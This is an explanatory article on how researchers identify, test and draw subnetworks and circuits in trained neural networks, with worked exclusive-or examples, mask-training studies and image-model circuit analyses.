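# Visualising subnetworks and circuits in trained neural networks

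## What subnetworks and circuits are, and what a picture of one shows

A neural network is a function built from many small arithmetic steps. Training sets the constants in those steps, billions of them in a modern language model, and a reader can learn next to nothing from a list of them about how the network arrives at an output. Researchers therefore look for a smaller piece of the network that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject, and draw it. The picture may be a grid of kept and removed weights, a coloured map of weight values, or a diagram of boxes and arrows. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

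A subnetwork and a circuit are different objects, though writers often use the words interchangeably for a part of a trained network. A good drawing of one is not by itself evidence for the other.

### The parts of a network

The basic part is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice of function is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the unit's activation. For a unit v that reads from units u, on input x:

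v(x) = ReLU( b_v + Σ_u w_(u→v) · u(x) )

Units are usually arranged in layers, with each unit taking input from the layer before. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with each input. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) treats a whole network as a directed graph without loops, with units as nodes and a weight on each edge. The simplest pictures are made from this graph.

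Language models have a more elaborate design, the transformer. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token position the model carries a list of numbers called the residual stream. Layers add to this stream without overwriting it, so at any depth it equals the token's initial representation plus everything that earlier components have written (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention heads bring in information from other token positions. Each head computes how much each position should draw on the others, then adds a weighted mix of their contents. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, expanding the stream into a larger set of units, applying a nonlinear function and projecting the result back. People who refer to a language model's neurons nearly always mean the units in the middle of these MLP layers.

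### An example small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, three hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h3 = ReLU(0.1·x1)

y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.1·h3

To within a hundredth, the output is exclusive-or: 1 if exactly one input is on, 0 otherwise.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y | y without h3 | y without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
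| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.01 |

The last two columns show ablation, which means removing a component to measure what depends on it. Without h3, the network computes exclusive-or exactly, slightly better than with h3. Without h2, the output at (1, 1) rises from 0.01 to 2.01, and the remaining network only counts the active inputs.

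Setting a unit to zero is only one way to remove it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a dataset. Zeroing is simpler, but if a unit is never near zero in ordinary use, zeroing it may push the network into a state it otherwise never enters. In this example, h2 averages 0.25 over the four inputs, and fixing it at that value gives outputs of −0.5, 0.5, 0.51 and 1.51. The network again fails to compute exclusive-or, but the errors differ from those produced by zeroing h2, so an ablation result is hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value.

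### A mask and a claim

A subnetwork is the part of a network that remains after applying a mask, which is a list of zeros and ones marking which weights or units to keep. In the example with three hidden units, the mask (1, 1, 0) keeps h1 and h2. The mask (0, 0, 1) also defines a subnetwork, although its outputs of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.01 are not useful. A mask does not show what the kept weights or units are for, even if it was learned by an optimisation procedure.

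A circuit is a subgraph together with a claim about what it does. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe it as a minimal subgraph responsible for a given task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) require the subgraph to contain at least one path from an input to an output. They divide an explanation into *where* in the network the computation happens and *what* algorithm it is. In the example, one might claim that h1 and h2 compute exclusive-or, with h1 detecting that at least one input is on and h2 detecting that both are.

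The mask (1, 1, 0) preserves the behaviour perfectly, but it does not establish that claim. Another reader could say that h1 counts the active inputs, h2 is the carry digit of a binary addition, and the output subtracts twice the carry to leave the sum digit. The edges and activations are the same under both accounts. To measure this ambiguity, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or, enumerated its possible subgraphs and ran each one as if it were the entire network. Eighty-five reproduced the function without error. For each, they searched for ways to label the units as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found an average of about 536 labellings per subgraph. This is an undercount, because it leaves out any gate spread over several units. The researchers grant that large models may be less ambiguous than these toy networks,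 but they add that anyone who thinks so has to show why.

A circuit does not always correspond to a subnetwork either. In the definition Arora and colleagues use, the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, and both nodes and edges may depend on the input. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a mask on its weights cannot keep a neuron at the fifth token and remove it at the sixth. Circuits whose nodes are directions across many units are even harder to match to a subnetwork, because such a node has no single unit to keep or delete.

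### How a drawing of weights can mislead

Suppose someone draws the example network and, to avoid clutter, shows only weights with an absolute value of 1.5 or more. Only one of the eight edges remains, the edge of weight −2 from h2 to the output. The drawing shows none of the inputs, so a reader can't tell what h2 responds to. It also omits h1, without which the network outputs 0, 0, 0.01 and −1.99.

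A lower threshold would fix this particular drawing, but not the deeper problem that the size of a single weight in a ReLU network is partly arbitrary. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z), so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains. Each hidden unit has its own free α, so each function corresponds to infinitely many weight settings.

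With α = 100, this rescaling turns h3, the unit the network doesn't need for exclusive-or, into ReLU(10·x1) with an output weight of 0.001. The product of the two weights is still 0.01, and every value of y is unchanged. Yet in a drawing where thickness follows weight, the edge into h3 is now five times as thick as any other. Rescaling also changes how the drawing shows units the network does need. With α = 2 for h2, the outgoing weight shrinks to −1, so its magnitude falls below the threshold and its edge disappears, while the two incoming weights rise to 2 and their edges appear.

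Activations are no more reliable as a guide. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that such rescaling can produce any ranking of units by activation variance.

 

Over the four inputs, the variances of h1, h2 and h3 are 0.5, about 0.19 and 0.0025. Rewriting h3 raises its variance to 25, so the idle unit ranks first. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* corrects this by multiplying each variance by the squared size of the unit's outgoing weights, which gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.000025 for any α.

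Path products, which multiply the weights along a route from input to output, are stable for the same reason. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses paths to build a pruning score that selects the same mask after any rescaling. But in its experiments, ordinary pruning by weight size reached the same accuracy after retraining, at pruning levels between 10% and 80%. Weight size can therefore be a useful rule of thumb for a network that hasn't been rescaled since training, but the thickness of a single line in a picture is still not a property of the function the network computes.

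The rule is not exact for the smoother functions that many language models use instead of ReLU. But the gated MLP layers of models such as Llama 3 can be rescaled in a similar way. Each unit multiplies a nonlinear part by a linear part, so multiplying the linear part's weights by a constant and dividing the outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged.

### Units with several meanings

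Each hidden unit in the example has a function that can be described in a phrase, but units in real networks often respond strongly to things that seem unrelated. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic units make diagrams misleading because a short label leaves out some of what the unit responds to. If a box is labelled "cat face" and its unit also responds to cars, the arrows leaving the box show the effects of both.

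The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction or unit that responds to an identifiable property of the input. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that if a group of neurons responds to many more features than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one feature.

A network could represent three features with only two units. The features can be arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane, with the units holding the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Each feature is read by projecting the current state onto its arrow and applying ReLU. If one feature is active, its own read-out is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. If two are active at once, each reads only 0.5. The scheme is useful as long as features are rarely active together. Its drawback is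 that the horizontal unit takes part in representing all three.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small trained networks of this kind and found clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, as researchers had seen in real models. Its authors expected this mix to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the exact geometry would.

Superposition implies polysemantic units, but units can also be polysemantic without superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, the simplest being features that are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the units. For example, if two features in two dimensions are rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, even though there are as many dimensions as features. Barez and colleagues therefore class superposition in large language models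 as a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

Much of the field has stopped drawing neurons as the nodes of a circuit and draws features instead. To find them, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Transcoders similarly use sparse features to approximate the computation of an MLP layer. The approximation is never perfect, and what it misses remains as an error term with no interpretation.

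Two lines of work from 2026 cast doubt on the need for sparse autoencoder features in circuits. Arora and colleagues tested circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had treated the outputs of the MLP layer as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, and got circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for scoring importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely, and circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no longer smaller. This is good evidence that neuron diagrams can be small, but it does not show that each neuron in them has one meaning.

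The second challenge is about what neurons mean. In an essay of October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped to establish the older view, argued that the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed, V-shaped contours. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he found that fox faces and V-shaped flames also excite it, while round forms inhibit it. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. thezvi also cautions that this figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in 2023. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely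 and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The audit is too preliminary to settle the matter, but it does show how much a picture of a circuit depends on its labels, since the box that once read "cat or car" would now read "pointed shape" even though the weights are the same.

### From the network to the page

Turning a trained network into a picture of a subnetwork or circuit takes three steps, and an error can enter at each. The first is identification, in which some procedure selects the subnetwork or circuit. In the example, one could ablate each hidden unit in turn and keep those whose removal stops the network from computing exclusive-or correctly, which yields h1 and h2 with six edges. The second step, reduction, makes the result small enough to read by deleting minor nodes and edges or merging similar ones. The two inputs in the example act only through their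 sum, so they could become a single node called "number of active inputs", which would reduce the six edges to four. The third step, rendering, turns what is left into an image with a layout, line thicknesses, colours and labels. Reduction and rendering can overlap, because drawing software often applies its own thresholds and groupings.

The drawing with one edge does not match the computed circuit, because identification returned six edges and the threshold removed five. An ablation test on the circuit would not reveal this, since it runs h1 and h2 with all their connections. The test returns a perfect result, which might then appear in the caption of a picture that shows neither input. A circuit's score applies to a drawing only if someone has checked what changed between the circuit and the drawing.

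Whether the circuit matches the network depends on the behaviour in question and on how much error one tolerates. Measures of faithfulness try to quantify this error. For exclusive-or, the circuit of h1 and h2 yields 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the network yields the same after rounding. But the circuit wrongly suggests that the network treats its two inputs alike. In the network, y is higher by 0.01 whenever x1 is on, and all of that difference passes through h3, which the circuit omits.

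A reader can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate picture of a faithful circuit. Someone who sees the label "exclusive-or" may expect an output near 1 whenever one input is on and the other off, but when x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, the output is 0.02. The circuit's output rises and then falls as the sum of the inputs increases, which agrees with exclusive-or on the only four cases tested. Nanda has a further worry of this kind about Cammarata's neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could, when it fires together with some other neuron, be part of a computation that has nothing to do with shape.

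## Pictures of subnetworks selected by masks

Researchers obtain masks in two ways. They can run a network on one input and record which units are active, or they can train a mask to keep only the weights that a chosen task needs. Because a trained mask is optimised for the task rather than recorded from the network's activity, the subnetwork it leaves may do something the full network never does.

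### Units active on one input

In the exclusive-or network from the previous section, the input (1, 0) activates h1 and h3 but not h2, so its mask is the bit string 101. The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give 000, 100 and 111. For any of these inputs, deleting the inactive units would not change the output, because they contribute zero. Rescaling a unit by a positive factor doesn't change its bit, because it can't move the unit's sum across zero. An activity mask therefore avoids the trouble with line thickness, but it does not separate useful units from idle ones, since the idle unit h3 is on for two of the four inputs.

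Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, used such strings to map how a network groups its inputs. They trained a network with three hidden layers on the handwritten digits of MNIST and recorded which of the 1,000 units in the last hidden layer were active for each of 10,000 test images. They plotted the strings with t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges points in a plane so that close neighbours in the original data stay close. The trained network's strings formed ten clear clusters, one per digit, with some 4s among the 9s where the network had confused the two. The same layer of an untrained network showed no structure. However, an untrained first hidden layer did show some, so clusters near the input are weak evidence that a network has learned anything.

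It is easy to read too much into distances on a t-SNE map. The algorithm turns the distances between strings into probabilities of being neighbours, using a separate scale for each point, and then searches for a two-dimensional layout with similar probabilities. The gap between two clusters is therefore not proportional to the number of units in which their strings differ, a wide cluster may be no more varied than a tight one, and the axes have no units of measurement. Each dot stands for an entire subnetwork, so the map does not show the units or connections inside it.

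Srivastava and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the layout. They classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar strings, and compared the errors with the network's own. For the two CIFAR sets of small colour photographs, they used maxout networks, in which a unit counts as active if it has the largest input in its group.

| Dataset | Network's own error | Error using only the bit strings |
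|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ReLU network) | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 34.5% | 43.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes (right label not among the top five) | 13.5% | 20.4% |

On digits, the pattern of active units predicts the class as well as the network's output does. On harder datasets, the strings lose more accuracy. Part of the loss on CIFAR-100 comes from discarding the sizes of the activations, since the same nearest-neighbour method had a lower error, 37.5%, when it used the actual values. The method is also less natural for units that are rarely exactly zero, including those in many language models, because someone has to choose a cut-off for "active". Srivastava and colleagues call that choice somewhat arbitrary for the older sigmoid units.

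### Training a mask for a chosen task

To train a mask, researchers start with a finished network and freeze its weights w. Each weight gets a mask entry m_i, and the optimiser looks for the mask that minimises

L_task(w ⊙ m) + λ · Σ_i m_i

Here w ⊙ m means the network with each weight multiplied by its mask entry. The first term measures errors on the chosen task, the second counts the kept weights, and λ is the penalty for each kept weight. If a weight makes no difference to the task, dropping it lowers the total by λ.

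Finding a good mask is difficult because a network with N weights has 2^N possible masks, and gradient descent cannot work with entries that jump from 0 to 1. Continuous sparsification gets around this by giving each weight an adjustable score s and using σ(βs) as its mask entry, where σ is a smooth S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. During training β rises from 1 to 200, so nearly every entry ends up close to 0 or 1. For example, a score of 0.02 gives an entry of 0.505 when β is 1 and 0.98 when β is 200. Another common method, which *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses, stretches the S-curve to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips it, so that entries can reach exactly 0 or 1 during training. A threshold then sets any remaining intermediate entries to 0 or 1.

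Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, preferred masks that are binary throughout, because fractional entries such as 0.3 or 0.8 would change the sizes of the weights and could therefore change the function they compute. Their method randomly sets each entry to 1 with probability σ(l_i), and to 0 otherwise, and training adjusts l_i. The forward pass uses the drawn 0 or 1, while the backward pass computes gradients as if the entry were a smooth value between 0 and 1, a trick known as the straight-through estimator. After training, they keep every weight whose probability is above one half.

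If the penalty λ is too low, the mask keeps weights the task doesn't need, and two tasks seem to share more weights than they do. If λ is too high, the mask drops weights the task needs. Csordás and colleagues set λ by training a mask on the network's full task, raising λ until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

### Do networks keep different jobs in different weights?

Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input told the network which to perform. They then trained a mask on each operation. In a second experiment, the network computed two sums, a + b and c + d, through separate inputs and outputs, with the sums presented one at a time. For each mask, they tested both the kept weights and the network that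 remained after removing them. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Mask trained on | Test | Accuracy on that task | Accuracy on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Keep only its weights | 100% | 0% |
| Addition | Remove its weights | 13% | 69% |
| Multiplication | Keep only its weights | 100% | 1% |
| Multiplication | Remove its weights | 17% | 20% |
| First sum, a + b | Keep only its weights | 100% | 1% |
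| First sum, a + b | Remove its weights | 20% | 94% |

Removal tests show that addition and multiplication are not perfectly separate, although they look it from the kept weights alone. The multiplication mask keeps 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, and without them the network can hardly multiply or add. The two sums separate far better, although they are the same operation, and the network had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where numbers enter and leave a network than on what the network does with them.

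A control experiment tested whether the method can detect sharing. It copied the input and output weights of one sum onto the other, so that nothing in the hidden layers distinguished the two sums. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a network uses separate subnetworks for different parts of a single task. The network had to pick which of four images broke a rule, for instance that one shape must be inside another and also touch it. They trained one mask for "inside" and one for "contact", then tested each on sets where the odd image broke either the mask's own half of the rule or the other half. If the network had separate parts for the two halves, the "inside" weights alone should do better on "inside" than on "contact", and removing them should leave the network better on "contact" than on "inside".

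The kept weights showed the expected difference for all the image models and a small language model, BERT-Small. Removing weights gave more mixed results. In image networks trained on "number" and "contact", removing the "contact" weights did selective damage, but removing the "number" weights mostly did not. Lepori and colleagues suggest that "contact" occupies a small module and "number" is more diffuse, but their weight counts fit this poorly. In one of the three networks, the "contact" masks kept about 8 million weights and the "number" masks fewer than half a million. A picture with few kept weights therefore does not show whether the subnetwork can be removed without damaging other functions.

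### Two masks in one drawing

*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) presents a software library that trains masks and draws one or two of them across a model's layers. Its example is a two-layer transformer trained on addition and multiplication, with a mask for each operation overlaid on the same blocks of weights. Most of each block is empty. The two masks coincide almost entirely in the first layer's MLP, but hardly overlap in the second layer's MLP and two of that layer's attention heads.

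The drawing shows where to look for weights that only one operation needs, but it doesn't establish that a shared first stage splits into an adder and a multiplier. In the double-addition experiment, two masks barely overlapped even though they selected weights for the same arithmetic, so little overlap doesn't by itself mean that two computations differ. The totals per layer also don't show whether a weight kept in one layer feeds a weight kept in the next.

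The amount of overlap also needs a baseline. The usual measure is intersection over union, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Two random masks that each keep half the weights score about 0.33, and two that each keep a tenth score about 0.05. The score can't exceed the size of the smaller mask divided by the size of the larger, so Csordás and colleagues also report overlap as a share of the smaller mask.

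These limits affect the layer-by-layer comparison in *Break It Down*. In one network, three masks trained for "inside" overlapped at 0.96 or more in every layer, while three trained for "number" overlapped at 0.13 to 0.52. The overlap between the two tasks was only 0.03 to 0.32, but Lepori and colleagues computed it from the weights common to all three masks for each task. The three "number" masks have few weights in common, and this alone lowers the between-task score.

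Similar masks can also reflect the tasks rather than anything the network has learned. *Double-Scoring* (2026) found that masks for related medical imaging tasks used similar parts of one frozen network. Because its search selects masks for their performance on each task, this similarity could arise even in a network that had learned none of the tasks.

### When the mask creates the computation

Suppose someone trains a mask on the exclusive-or network for a new task, reporting the value of x2. A perfect solution keeps the weight from x2 to h1 and the weight from h1 to the output, and deletes the other six, so the output equals x2. In the full network, no unit holds x2 by itself, and the output matches x2 only when x1 is off. The mask therefore created a copying routine by deleting the weight that mixes in x1, rather than finding one already there.

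The same is possible in much larger networks. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) recounts that search methods can find subnetworks that perform well even in fixed, randomly initialised networks. This problem could have affected the "inside" masks, because they were trained to accept any image with one shape inside another, while the full network had learned to reject such images if the shapes did not touch.

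Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated their procedure on random networks. The kept weights again did better on their own half of the rule, so this test could not distinguish a trained network from a random one. Removing the mask's weights did show a difference. In a random ResNet50, an image network, removal reduced all performance to chance, and in a random BERT-Small it often left the network better on the half it should have lost. With this control, three of the six ResNet50 results did not differ significantly from random: "inside" and "contact" in networks trained on that pair, and "number" in networks trained with "contact". The other ResNet50 results and all the language results did differ significantly. The comparison still favours the trained networks somewhat, because the researchers chose the mask settings that gave each trained network the largest removal effect on validation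 data, then reused those settings for the random networks without a new search.

To check whether a trained mask had created a new computation, Csordás and colleagues applied it to only the early or only the late layers and left the rest of the network whole. If it had, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only a little in every case except a very large double-addition network with its early layers masked. A smaller version of that network behaved like the others.

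A mask can also preserve a network's behaviour on the examples used to train the mask but change it on other inputs. In the student project *Subnetworks and Superposition*, Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan trained masks on a polysemantic filter in the image model AlexNet that responds to both dogs and stripes. The masks separated the two responses while keeping only a small fraction of the network, but they sometimes changed the filter's activations considerably on images they had not been trained on.

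Some newer methods build safeguards into the objective. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) penalises a mask when the masked network's estimates of how good each action is differ from the original network's. This penalty would rule out the x2 mask, whose outputs are nothing like the original's, but a mask can still match the original's outputs by computing them differently. The penalty also doesn't help with a subtask like "inside", because the full network has no separate output for it to match.

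*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) uses a method called DiscoGP, which trains masks on weights and edges together. It adds a training term that pushes the network towards random guessing when the selected parts are removed, which discourages masks that leave the rest of the network able to do the task. But passing the removal test is weaker evidence once the test is part of training, and a mask can pass by including a few weights that the whole network depends on. The x2 mask passes this way, because the exclusive-or network never outputs anything near 1 without the mask's two weights.

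*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a stricter test. If the deleted weights are irrelevant, partly restoring some of them should make no difference, even when an adversary chooses which ones. Earlier learned masks are very unlikely to pass, according to the paper, though it infers this from how researchers trained them. In the exclusive-or network, the x2 mask fails this test, because restoring the weight from x1 to h1 at half strength raises the mask's output at (1, 0) from 0 to 0.5. With the mask that keeps h1 and h2, restoring the weights of h3 at any strength up to the original changes the output by at most 0.01.

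## Circuits between visual features in image models

A mask does not show what its units respond to, but in image models researchers can often find out by looking at the images that activate each unit most strongly. They can then draw a circuit with labelled parts, such as window and wheel detectors feeding into a car detector.

Many of these models are convolutional networks, including InceptionV1, the model with the cat-and-car neuron. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which is a map of activations across the image. Each activation is the usual weighted sum and ReLU, computed from a small window, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 positions, in every channel of the previous layer. A channel uses the same weights at every position, so researchers treat the whole channel as one neuron. A kernel is the small grid of weights that links one input channel to one output channel.

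### Labels for both ends of a weight

A weight of 0.4 between two channels means only that activity in the first raises activity in the second. The connection might help the network recognise a wheel or detect a blurred background, depending on what the two channels respond to. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore starts by understanding the neurons, then turns to the weights that connect them. The first layer is an exception because its inputs are red, green and blue pixels, so anyone can view its kernels directly as small colour images.

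For deeper layers, the usual source of labels is feature visualisation. The procedure starts from an image x of random noise, computes how the unit's activation a(x) would change with each pixel, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation:

x ← x + η · ∇a(x)

∇a(x) gives the sensitivity of the activation to each pixel, and η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the image contains patterns that strongly activate the unit. For a first-layer unit, the activation is a weighted sum of pixels, so the gradient is the kernel itself and the procedure reproduces the weights as an image. For a deeper unit, the gradient passes back through every earlier layer, and the result may show fur, a snout or a field of curves. Researchers usually constrain the search, because an unconstrained one tends to produce noise that activates the unit but has no recognisable content.

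*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program, and feature visualisations to the variable names an engineer would assign while working out what the program does.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) count an image optimised to excite a unit as causal evidence, because everything in it is there to make the unit fire more. The image may show only one of several things that excite the unit, so they pair it with the dataset photographs that excite the unit most, which can reveal a second kind of stimulus. Whether readers judge a unit correctly from these pictures has to be tested separately.

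Olah and colleagues' most thorough example is a family of curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each detector responds to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Besides using the two kinds of picture, the researchers drew artificial curves and checked that the detectors did not respond to straight lines or sharp corners. They also rotated photographs and found that as one detector stopped responding, the detector for the next orientation began to respond. They acknowledge that the detectors might also respond to a rare second stimulus, but these tests support the label "curve" much better than a single optimised image does.

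### A circuit read from its weights

The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. Choosing one input channel and one output channel leaves a two-dimensional grid, which can be drawn with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones. Researchers label each of the two channels with a feature visualisation.

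In the curve circuit, simpler curve detectors feed the detectors in mixed3b through 5 by 5 grids of weights. Olah and colleagues show the grid that links an early detector to a later one of the same orientation. Its strong positive weights lie along the shape of curve that the later detector detects. The early detector responds to a short stretch of curve, so the later one adds up evidence for short stretches at positions where they would form a longer curve.

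A smaller, made-up grid shows how a layout of weights becomes a preference for a shape:

top row: 0, 1, 0

middle row: 1, −1, 1

bottom row: 0, 0, 0

Suppose the bias is −2 and the early detector outputs 1 wherever it finds a short segment. Segments at the top and on both sides, forming an arch, give a weighted sum of 3, so the unit outputs 1. Segments all along the middle row give a sum of 1, and segments at all nine positions give 2, so the unit outputs 0 for both. Without the bias, all three patterns would excite the unit, but a drawing of the grid doesn't show the bias.

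Reading an algorithm off a network's weights in this way also ignores many weaker connections. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the account of the curve circuit by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the algorithm they had read off InceptionV1. The artificial neurons approximated InceptionV1's on synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, so the algorithm is enough to produce this behaviour. The weaker connections could still matter for other kinds of images.

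The weights between curve detectors are relatively easy to interpret because each detector has a simple label. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

### From hundreds of input channels to one picture

A neuron deep in the network may have hundreds of input channels, each with its own grid of weights. Voss and colleagues mostly choose the inputs with the largest weights and show their grids side by side. For two related families of neurons, such as early and late curve detectors, they arrange the grids in a table with one family along each edge, which makes regular changes with orientation easy to see. They leave out many small weights and say they do not know how much these matter.

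Another option is to merge the input channels instead of dropping most of them. For a neuron with a 5 by 5 window and 100 input channels, the weights fill a matrix W of 25 rows, one per position, and 100 columns, one per channel. Matrix factorisation approximates it as a product:

W ≈ P · Q

With three factors, Q has 3 rows and 100 columns, and each row describes a group of channels that the neuron tends to use together. P has 25 rows and 3 columns, and gives the amount of each group at each position. Using the three amounts at each position as red, green and blue values turns the 2,500 weights into one coloured grid of 25 squares. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative amounts, so the groups cannot cancel each other out. Ordinary NMF also requires non-negative weights, but these weights can be negative, so Voss and colleagues use a variant called one-sided NMF.

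The coloured grid shows where a neuron weights its inputs similarly, but not what those inputs are. If each neuron has its own factors, red may also stand for different channels in two neighbouring grids. This matters little for patterns that don't depend on the identity of the channels, such as the weight banding described by Voss and colleagues. In models that average each channel over all positions just before the output, the weights of many neurons in the last few convolutional layers form horizontal stripes, which are easy to see when the neurons' coloured grids are shown together.

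A single factorisation can also cover a family of neurons. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side of their window and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Voss and colleagues factorised the incoming weights of six of these detectors and found that two factors, one for fine texture and one for smoothness, explained much of the weights' structure. The six detectors combine these factors in different spatial arrangements. However, a factor can have several meanings, and it does not correspond to a unit with its own ReLU.

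Feature visualisation can label directions as well as single neurons. At each position in a neuron's window, the weights over all input channels form a direction, and Voss and colleagues generate an image for each direction. For a car neuron, the grid of images shows windows above wheels. The method works badly when one position responds to two very different things, because it produces only one image per position.

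Many interesting connections span more than one layer. To draw these, Voss and colleagues compute expanded weights by multiplying the weights along every route between two units and adding up the products, ignoring any ReLUs in between. For example, one neuron in mixed3b combines several detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights from an earlier layer show that these detectors together respond to an absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights can also be used to skip bottleneck layers, which often have polysemantic units because they squeeze many channels into a few.

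Leaving out the ReLU can hide a strong connection completely. Let t be the amount of fine texture on the left of a window and s the amount on the right, and build a boundary detector from two units:

A = ReLU(t − s), B = ReLU(s − t), boundary = A + B

The expanded weights from t and s to the boundary detector are both 1 − 1 = 0, even though its output is the absolute difference between t and s and depends on nothing else. More texture on the left raises the output if the left side already has more than the right, and lowers it otherwise. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a real boundary detector in mixed3b. A neuron two layers before the boundary detector strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed into it, but the expanded weights from that neuron to the boundary detector are nearly zero.

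### Pruning a network down to one feature

In the best-known car circuit, from *Zoom In*, three kernels specify where windows, wheels and car bodies should appear. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, ask what justifies leaving out every other connection into the car feature, and how much of the feature's behaviour remains without them. The diagram also traces the car feature back only one layer, so it doesn't explain how the network builds the wheel feature.

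Their method selects connections automatically and follows them back to the pixels. Let f(x) be a feature's activation on image x in the full network, and g(x) its activation after pruning. With a budget of κ kernels, they want to keep the set that minimises

Σ_i | f(x_i) − g(x_i) |

Hamblin and colleagues keep the network's weights frozen, as in mask training, but score each kernel separately instead of optimising a mask. For each value a in the map that a kernel contributes, they multiply a by the gradient ∂f/∂a to estimate how much f would change if a were zero. They average the absolute value of this product over the map and keep the κ kernels with the highest averages.

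For 60 channels in each of several networks, selecting by this score or either of two similar ones preserved activations better than selecting by weight size. Hamblin and colleagues then pruned circuits for all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In a version trained with a penalty favouring sparse weights, every channel's activations still correlated above 0.99 with the originals when half of the relevant kernels remained. As more kernels were removed, some features degraded quickly, while others survived with only 0.1% of their kernels.

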